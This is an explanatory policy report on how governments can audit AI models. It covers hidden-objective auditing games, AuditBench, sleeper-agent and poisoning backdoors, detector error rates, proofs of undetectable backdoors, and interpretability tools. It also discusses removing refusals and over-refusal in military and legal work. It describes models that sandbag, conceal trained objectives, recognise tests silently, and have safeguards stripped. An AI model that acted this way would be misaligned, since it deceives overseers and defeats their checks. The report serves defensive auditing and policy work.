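CAISI reported only on how Chinese models behaved in its reviews, although it could download their weights and examine their internal activity. Researchers measure how much such an examination adds by training a model to misbehave in secret and testing whether other people, or AI agents, can discover the misbehaviour. Auditors often succeed when the behaviour shows up in ordinary use, or when they have an unaltered version of the model to compare it with. They have no dependable way to find a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

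### An auditing game with four teams

Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers, and a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to make this its objective and to conceal it. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. The fourth team, which had neither the weights nor the training data, did not.

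The game showed that people can uncover a concealed objective without knowing what to look for. It is weaker evidence that auditors need the weights, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. The training data might have helped the other teams more than the weights did, and most developers of open-weight models withhold it. A single team can also fail through bad luck or lack of skill, so this result doesn't show that teams with the same access would usually fail. Marks and colleagues could not rerun the game with the same people, because they already knew the answer.

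One technique from the study shows that holding the weights can help even an auditor who never looks inside the model. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation. Marks and colleagues had theirs write the user's side, where it might reveal things it had learned to hide in its own replies. This requires control over the exact text the model processes, including the markers that separate the speakers. Anyone who runs the model has that control, while the customer of a hosted model has it only if the vendor allows it.

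Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which some models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell which ones did. This matters to a government that relies on test scores to decide whether a model is dangerous.

### AuditBench and its 56 models

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, some flatter every user, and some give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models, and discouraged all of them from confessing to it.

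The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses. An AI judge decided whether any of them was right. The researchers ran every audit 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent could do besides ordinary chat | Needs the weights? | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | No | 35.5% |
| Write the start of the model's answer | No, but needs control of the prompt format | 51.6% |
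| Have the model write the user's messages | No, but needs control of the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Have the model continue plain text | No, but needs control of the prompt format | 58.0% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of inputs for the agent. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

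Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped only with the easiest models, where the five tested raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With models given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

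Extra information could make the auditing agent perform worse. The honesty tool often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In other cases the agent had the right clue but missed its meaning. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool showed internal activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

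The agent's success could also depend heavily on its tools. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that often match recognisable concepts. These concepts included AI governance, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. When the agent could write the start of the model's answer, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

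A state should not assume that these percentages would apply to its own audits. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably make better use of the evidence. But the researchers had added the behaviours by brief fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops over a whole training run. The scoring was also generous, since an audit could count as successful despite nine wrong guesses. An inspector who made nine false accusations against a supplier would quickly lose credibility.

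Audits that rely on reading answers may also become less effective. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases. Auditors without access to the internals did better on models that stated the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a strong correlation of 0.79. These auditors would have less evidence if a model reasoned without writing down its steps.

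### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

A backdoor is harder to find than a general bias because the model behaves normally until its trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a backdoor could survive the safety training meant to remove bad behaviour, and that larger models were more likely to retain it. They planted their backdoors after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from text gathered largely from the web. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether an outsider could plant a backdoor by publishing text for developers to collect.

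In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

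In this experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise both the smallest models and the largest, which were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Fine-tuning gave similar results: a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on files from many contributors can't count on a large number of good files to dilute a few bad ones.

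Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model the size of Amazon Ergo, which has about 85 times as many weights as the largest model in the study.

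The risk applies to closed models too, because their developers train on web text. Outsiders cannot search that text for poisoned documents as they can with Apertus's training data.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose a ministry gives a model 1,000 typical requests and finds nothing wrong. It can calculate how high the failure rate might still be. If the model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent, randomly chosen tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

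(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the ministry can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A ministry that makes a million requests a month, like the one in the cost example for KIPITZ and GovAI, could still have thousands of failures a month.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million requests still possible |
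|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To be confident that a model fails no more than once in a million requests, the ministry needs about three million tests without a failure. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of catching a failure. Three million requests would cost €57,000 at the hosted price assumed earlier, or take one of the ministry's own servers about 12 days.

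Checking the answers is the larger job. Staff would need 50,000 hours to check three million answers at a minute each. An AI judge would be quicker, but it might miss the one real failure, and if it wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, staff would have 3,000 false alarms to read.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the requests the model will receive in use, but an attacker with a backdoor can deliberately send the trigger. If the trigger were four words in a particular order, each from a list of 10,000, there would be 10¹⁶ possibilities. Even if each of the three million tests tried a different one, the chance of hitting the trigger would be about one in three billion. The bound of one in a million could therefore be correct for ordinary requests even if the attacker succeeds every time.

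More tests of the same kind would hardly change this, nor would having the weights if the ministry used them only for those tests. A fault can also depend on an ordinary word that the testers didn't think to include. CrowdStrike, for example, got weaker code from DeepSeek-R1 when a request mentioned Tibet.

### Backdoor detectors and their errors

Some detectors look for triggers without using the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested one such method on six fine-tuned open-weight models. The method repeatedly feeds a model's answer back to it as the next input. It found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers repeated the same prompt. On clean models, the method raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds, while repeating the prompt raised none in 1,200.

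A 2% success rate per round is still useful because an auditor can run many rounds. If the rounds were independent and the model were average, an auditor who ran 100 of them would find the backdoor 89% of the time. The auditor would also get at least one false alarm on about 16% of clean models. But neither method found anything on one of the six models, and an auditor can't tell in advance whether a new model will be like that one.

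Other detectors examine the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) analyses how fine-tuning has changed a model and compares the changes with those in clean examples. The method flagged every backdoored model in the study. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had merely been trained with a different setting. After a correction it flagged none of the six. This is encouraging, but by the same reasoning as for clean tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% with only six clean models. The method separated backdoored models from clean ones less clearly in two other model families, and for one of them the threshold depended on a single clean model.

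*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner rated clean models "suspicious", and an earlier version reacted to a harmless tutorial on encoding text. The study does not establish how often the scanner would find an unfamiliar kind of backdoor, which is what a government would most want to know.

Detectors that need an original version or clean examples suit the common case where a contractor delivers a fine-tuned version of a public model, since the ministry can download the original and compare the two. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. These detectors are less useful for checking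 the public model itself, because no earlier version is known to be clean.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest developer can, in some settings, plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

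"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. An inspector with unlimited computing power might still tell the two models apart.

One theorem shows that a dishonest developer can make a backdoored version of any classifier that is hard to tell from the original. Without the developer's secret key, an inspector who can only submit inputs and see outputs can't feasibly find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and most online banking security relies on the same assumption. It also shows that someone who sees backdoored inputs can't use them to make new ones.

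The other theorem is more surprising because it holds even when the inspector can also examine the weights and the training data. The developer uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that training requires. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model built on random features, not the much larger transformers behind today's language models. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

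*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the second kind of result to neural networks in general. The construction is purely theoretical, and it works only if the developer scrambles the finished model with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. For language models, the proof also assumes a way to hide a signal in normal-looking text, because a changed word is visible, unlike a change in the last digit of a number.

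| Result | What the inspector can examine | Models covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, inputs and outputs | Answers only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | Weights and training data | Two simple kinds built on random features | Hardness of certain lattice or graph problems |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Obfuscated networks; language models in theory | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions; for language models, also a way to hide signals in text |

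Developers do not normally scramble open-weight models in this way, so none of these theorems shows that a backdoor in Kimi or Gemma would be undetectable to someone with the weights. The theorem about inputs and outputs applies more widely and is a serious argument against relying only on questioning a model from outside. A state that holds the weights does not face that limit, but the detectors available today are still unreliable.

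Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only mislabel training examples can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection. If a model can learn from poisoned examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, backdoored models recognised a learnable trigger with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders reached 85 to 93%. When the trigger rule was too hard to learn, both did no better than chance.

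Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, so the result is about working out how a known backdoor operates. It would be most useful after an incident. If a ministry had logged enough requests that set off the backdoor, its staff could train a filter to recognise similar ones without waiting for the developer. When Kaneko's defender instead used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers, the search worked for simple triggers but mostly failed for the most complex.

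A dishonest developer has more options than someone who poisons web pages, because it controls the weights and the whole training process. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor requires access to more than the training labels. A state can therefore expect more from its own defences against poisoned web pages than against a dishonest developer.

Users may sometimes be able to defend against a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that users can weaken or even remove some backdoors this way, without the weights. Their methods require mathematical regularities in the correct answers, which are unlikely to exist for a task such as drafting a letter. The 2022 paper suggests making the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure with honestly chosen random numbers. That would cost the trainer far more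 than ordinary training, and it does not solve the problem for a government that relies on the developer to design the procedure.

### What interpretability tools can do in late 2026

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. If researchers could explain a model completely, an inspector could see the mechanism that responds to the trigger and would not need to guess the trigger itself. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards such explanations, but a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to obtain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,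 December 2025) described.

Partial tools are already in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that describes a model's internal activity in words. One part of the tool writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the original activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve useful information.

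Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so in its answers. This matters to an inspector because a model may behave better when it detects a test. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool could identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. Most governments that hold open weights also lack the training data.

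*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make these rarer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by changing the method. They also found that prolonged training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. An inspector should therefore treat a description as a lead and confirm it another way.

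Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

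This strengthens the case for access to internal activity. A state can run such tools on an open-weight model without permission, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their training code and finished versions for several popular open models. Outside auditors of a closed model can do only what the vendor allows. However, the vendor employs the specialists who build the tools, and a ministry that downloads the tools may have nobody who can tell a real finding from a false one.

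Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanations. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small computing units in a network, even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata thinks the field misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, inspectors could study a model's parts directly, without first training another model to untangle them. They would still have to work out how those parts combine to produce a behaviour that may appear only in response to a particular phrase.

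## Changing or removing a model's safeguards

A state that holds a model's weights can keep the developer's safeguards, loosen the ones that block lawful work, train out a political slant or add its own limits. These changes often alter other behaviour unintentionally, so an agency has to test the whole model again. Anyone else who downloads the weights can also change the model, and so far determined attempts to remove refusals have succeeded.

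### Refusals that block lawful work

Most agencies have little reason to change what a model refuses to do. The model that compares names on diplomas for Ukraine's economy ministry, for example, will seldom get a request that its developer trained it to decline. Soldiers, police officers and prosecutors are more likely to encounter refusals, because their work routinely involves violence, weapons and crime.

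*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse military questions. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might refuse as unsafe. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military models made by their own company, EdgeRunner AI.

| Model | Weights public? | Answered | Refused |
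|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 48.4% | 48.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | No | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | 22.3% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 2.9% | 96.7% |

In the remaining cases the model gave an evasive answer, returned nothing or lacked the information. Claude returned nothing 12.8% of the time, probably because of a filter outside the model. A vendor could switch off such a filter for a military customer without retraining the model.

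The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so these refusal rates don't apply to everyday military paperwork. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are unsuitable. Still, the differences between models are large, and they don't match the split between open and closed models. An army that finds gpt-oss useless for this work could try Gemma before it modifies any model.

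In criminal justice, a harmless instruction can make a model refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small open-weight models, of the kind a court could run on its own premises, using real legal documents and harmless questions that look dangerous. Telling a model that it was working in a legal role raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20, a bigger increase than from a known jailbreak prompt, which developers train models to resist. An earlier version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), found a much weaker effect in German than in French. A Swiss court could therefore find that the same tool answers a clerk working in German but refuses one working in French. The court might fix much of the problem by rewording the model's standing instructions, without changing the weights.

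### Reducing refusals, removing slant and adding limits

EdgeRunner had already trained one of its military models from gpt-oss-20b. After the military training, the model answered 3% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the original model. The company then altered the weights specifically to reduce refusals, and the share rose to 69.5%.

That version scored 2% lower on average across the company's tests of military knowledge. A stronger alteration raised the share of questions answered to 93%, but military scores fell by 14% and general ones by almost 6%. Scores fell by 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but by only 4% on cyber questions. On a public test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, even the milder version lost 13%. FitzGerald and colleagues found no pattern in the failures, except that the model's reasoning was wrong more often. A confident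 wrong answer may be worse for a medic than a refusal, after which the medic would at least consult a manual.

EdgeRunner concludes that altering a finished model is a stopgap and that armies need models trained for military work without the unwanted refusals. The company hopes to sell such models, but its own figures support the conclusion about altering finished ones.

The best-known attempt to remove slant is *R1 1776*, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 from the American AI search company Perplexity. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning ability without first dealing with the model's censorship and bias. The company trained the model further and tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human and AI judges looking for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity reports that the new version matched the original in mathematics and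 reasoning.

Perplexity had no access to DeepSeek's training data, but it changed R1's political answers without obvious harm to the model's main skills. The evidence is Perplexity's own, however, and the model card covers only censorship, mathematics and reasoning. It doesn't include a test for the insecure code that CrowdStrike later got from R1. A ministry that adopts the modified model also accepts Perplexity's choice of sensitive topics and its judges' view of what counts as a sanitised answer. The model could still be slanted on topics that weren't tested.

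A government can also add limits, either in the model or around it. The Apertus team trained its model on a charter of principles, and Ukraine's digital ministry put a gateway between Diia's users and Gemini. Staff can read, correct or replace a gateway in an afternoon, but it protects only the requests that pass through it. A limit trained into the weights stays with the model wherever it is used, though later training may erode it.

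### What else changes

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training a model on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its safeguards, though less than training on harmful data did. The researchers tested Meta's open-weight Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The effect is not inevitable, since gpt-oss-20b kept its refusals after EdgeRunner trained it on a great deal of military material. But an agency can't know beforehand whether fine-tuning will weaken its model's safeguards.

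In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced it by training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. After the training, 40.7% of the model's answers to a set of general questions counted as misaligned, up from none before. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

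The researchers then tried to repair the model by pushing its internal activity towards honesty. Its honesty score rose as high as 79.4%, well above where it had started, but more than a fifth of its general answers were still misaligned. An agency that ran only the honesty test would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original. Restoring a saved copy of the earlier version is safer.

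The experiments used data chosen for being bad, such as reckless investment tips, which ministries don't usually train models on. Real archives mix good and bad material, so any effect would probably be much weaker. But they do contain bad advice, discriminatory decisions and shortcuts that inspectors later condemned, so someone has to decide which files to train on.

Reading those files may not be enough to screen them if another model wrote some of them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate only sequences of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. An official checking the data would have seen nothing wrong, so a ministry that uses a model to write training examples should test that model first.

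Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour also varied considerably from one test question to another. A model's internal activity on a question before the training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. With more work, this might help an agency that holds the weights choose its test questions. For now, the practical lesson is to test the model on many subjects.

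### Tests to repeat after every change

Tse and colleagues advise developers to re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, training methods or tools. This advice also suits agencies, but an agency should repeat all its tests after any change to the weights, because the change can affect parts of the model that seem unrelated. For example, nobody would have expected training a model on financial advice to make its other answers worse.

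| Test | Why a change could affect the result |
|---|---|
| Lawful requests that staff need answered, in every working language | Military training left EdgeRunner's model refusing 97% of the veterans' questions |
| Requests the model should still refuse | Harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards in the 2023 experiments |
| Accuracy on the agency's own tasks, subject by subject | Fewer refusals cost EdgeRunner's model 24% on one subject and 4% on another |
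| Honesty and advice on unrelated subjects | Training on risky financial advice spoiled 41% of Llama's general answers |
| Slant on sensitive questions, in every working language | Kimi K2 Thinking's slant was far stronger in Chinese than in English |
| Hijacking, if the model runs an agent | Developers often train models to resist planted instructions and to refuse harmful requests together |

An agency is more likely to skip the test on unrelated subjects than any other, but that test can take very few questions. If a model gives bad answers to 40.7% of general questions, the chance that its answers to ten random ones all look fine is 0.593¹⁰, or about 0.5%. Rarer faults take more questions to find. If 2% of the model's answers are bad, the agency would need to ask about 150 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

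Changing the standing instructions or an outside filter does not change the model's weights, so a shorter version of the tests should be enough. That version should always include the lawful requests, because one sentence about a legal role affected refusals.

### How well safeguards resist deliberate removal

A deliberate attacker can weaken a model's safeguards more than an agency is likely to by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with extra protection against tampering. Every model lost its refusals under at least one form of attack while keeping most of its general ability.

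When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss in August 2025, it expected that people could remove the model's safeguards. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how dangerous the model would be without them, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Simulating a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars, they reduced refusals to almost zero without loss of ability, and then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

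The result still performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. It beat o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the others. The two scored about the same on tests run with SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" risk, the level at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

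This was a responsible way to decide on a release, and few developers have published anything as thorough. But it showed only that gpt-oss, a 2025 model, was not capable enough to be very dangerous. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since, and a developer would have to repeat the exercise for each stronger one. Wallace and colleagues also compared their retrained model with rival open models they had not retrained, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those.

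A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing documents related to biological threats from the training text of some of them. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents, and filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

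Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text, however, soon disabled a safeguard that the researchers had added to a finished model to disrupt its processing of dangerous subjects. A ministry that adapts a model to its own files is therefore much less likely to undo a filter than an added safeguard.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their tests used fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for real threat knowledge, and that 300 million tokens is not much training. They think the harder part for an attacker would be getting good material, since the research dataset they used, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool.

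That last weakness can be useful to a government. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed vendor could keep knowledge of a sensitive subject out of its model and give only trusted users access to a library on that subject. A state could do the same on its own servers. It could restrict the documents to its biodefence laboratory, and nobody would have to remove safeguards from the weights.

Filtering a model's training data has to be thorough to have much effect. OpenAI screened gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and used about half as much of some biological datasets as it had for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on the biology tests.

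The largest public trial of filtering so far is Moonshot's attempt to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming data. Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version.

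The filtering doubled the share of tasks Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, leaving it with a score of 81%. It may also have kept Moonshot from setting a record among open models, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Even with the filtering, Moonshot released a model that was far better at hacking than its earlier Kimi K3, which had scored 33.3%.

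The effect was probably so much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as writing software, so a model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking, even without being trained on it. Rare biological facts are easier to leave out. Second, Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, so the new filter could not remove anything K3 had already learned. The 81% figure is for the model as released, before anyone has trained it on the missing material.

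### Weighing the case for modified models

The argument for letting a state loosen safeguards is strongest when a safeguard designed for the general public interferes with a specialist's job. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to use has good reason to make its model wary of questions about nerve agents, but an army medic has good reason to ask them. The medic's employer is responsible for the medic's conduct and knows what the law allows, while the developer does not know who is asking. Vendors of closed models can fix such refusals, as Anthropic and its partners did for the Centers for Disease Control, but the agency has to request the change and wait for it.

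Opponents worry about leaks, insiders and secrecy, but these concerns are not equally serious. Stealing a copy of Gemma that an army had only made more willing to answer would gain a thief little, because criminals can already make such a version themselves. The theft would be serious if the army had also trained the model on secret files or taught it to attack networks. FitzGerald and colleagues want state-of-the-art security even for military models trained only on public information, because a model can combine scattered facts into something more useful than any one of them. That seems right for an army, and it makes self-hosting more expensive.

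Misuse by insiders is a more ordinary danger. Suppose a detective asks a police model to find a former partner's new address and daily routine. An unmodified model might refuse, but one altered to answer everything would help, and it could be connected to databases that outsiders can't reach. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend removing only the refusals that interfere with a mission and keeping the rest, including those that protect people from harassment and guard their personal information. The agency has to test whether a change can be that precise. Refusals are a weak defence against a determined insider, and access rules and logs of each officer's requests are more effective.

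The hardest objection to answer is that a ministry can alter its own copy of an open-weight model without telling anyone outside. The public, the courts and even the ministry's own staff would still see the same product name. By contrast, the Pentagon had to ask OpenAI for fewer refusals.

An agency should therefore have to show that real, lawful work is being blocked, and that neither another model nor better instructions would fix this. Based on the published figures, some military and criminal-justice work would probably qualify. A general preference for a model that never refuses requests would not be enough, and the loss of accuracy is a reason against such a model even for people who don't share the other concerns.

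### Records and approvals

Good records can deal with most of the secrecy. The EU's duties for companies and agencies that modify a model rarely reach changes this small, so a government would have to require the records itself. For each altered version, a useful file would contain:

- a digital fingerprint of the weights before and after, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number
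- the data used, where it came from, and which model wrote any of it
- the lawful requests that the old version refused, and the legal basis for answering them
- the results of every test in the table above, for both versions
- the names of the people who asked for the change, made it and approved it
- who may use the new version, and the date on which permission runs out.

The file should cover standing instructions and outside filters as well, since staff can loosen a limit there without touching the weights.

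In the army medic's case, the medical service would submit the questions the model had refused. A lawyer would confirm that medics are allowed to have the answers. Technicians would make the change and run the tests, and an official outside the medical service would look at both sets of results before approving it. If the new version answered the medics' questions but had become less accurate about drug doses, that official could send it back. Approval would cover only medics and would lapse when the army moved to a new base model, which might not need changing.

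An inspector from outside the ministry should be able to see the file and use both the altered model and the original, since an audit works better when the two can be compared. The inspector can check the fingerprint on the running servers to confirm that the model in use is the one in the file, then put the same questions to both versions, including questions the ministry did not think to ask.

An army or a police force would have to keep much of the file secret. A ministry could still publish how many altered models it uses, what kinds of work it uses them for, and which categories of refusal it has removed. Journalists could then ask why a model used for welfare claims no longer refuses to profile people.

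## Outside audits and government approval of closed models

A ministry that uses a closed model over a network can't keep a complete file of that kind, because the vendor holds the weights and decides when to change them. The ministry relies instead on its contract with the vendor, any government approval of the service, and outside auditors. In the United States, the contract and the approval mostly concern data and security. An auditor with deep access could find out much more about a model's behaviour, but in January 2026 the best audits reached only the lowest of four proposed levels of assurance.

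### What OpenAI promises US agencies

More than a million US government employees had access to ChatGPT by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). That month the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, announced a new agreement with OpenAI. It runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028, with no licence fee and a 50% discount on usage.

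In April, GSA approved a government version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, with addenda on procurement law, security and personal data. An agency's order can add to these terms or override them.

| Subject | What OpenAI promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The service will match its documentation "in all material respects" | Accuracy, fitness for a particular use, correction of defects |
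| Data | No training on the agency's data; answers generated and data stored in the US; notice of a personal data breach within 72 hours | Some processing, such as indexing and analytics, may happen abroad |
| Uptime | No material reduction in the service without the government's consent | Any figure for availability |
| Liability | Damages up to the fees the agency paid in the previous 12 months | Anything above that, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence |
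| Security approval | "Commercially reasonable efforts" to keep it | Responsibility for the agency's own compliance |

The missing uptime figure may appear elsewhere, since TechTarget's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* lists service-level agreements among the product's features. A more serious gap is the lack of a guarantee about the model's behaviour. OpenAI provides the service "as is", and the agency is solely responsible for checking whether an answer is accurate. A paying customer therefore gets little more assurance about behaviour than someone who downloads an open-weight model under a licence that disclaims all warranties.

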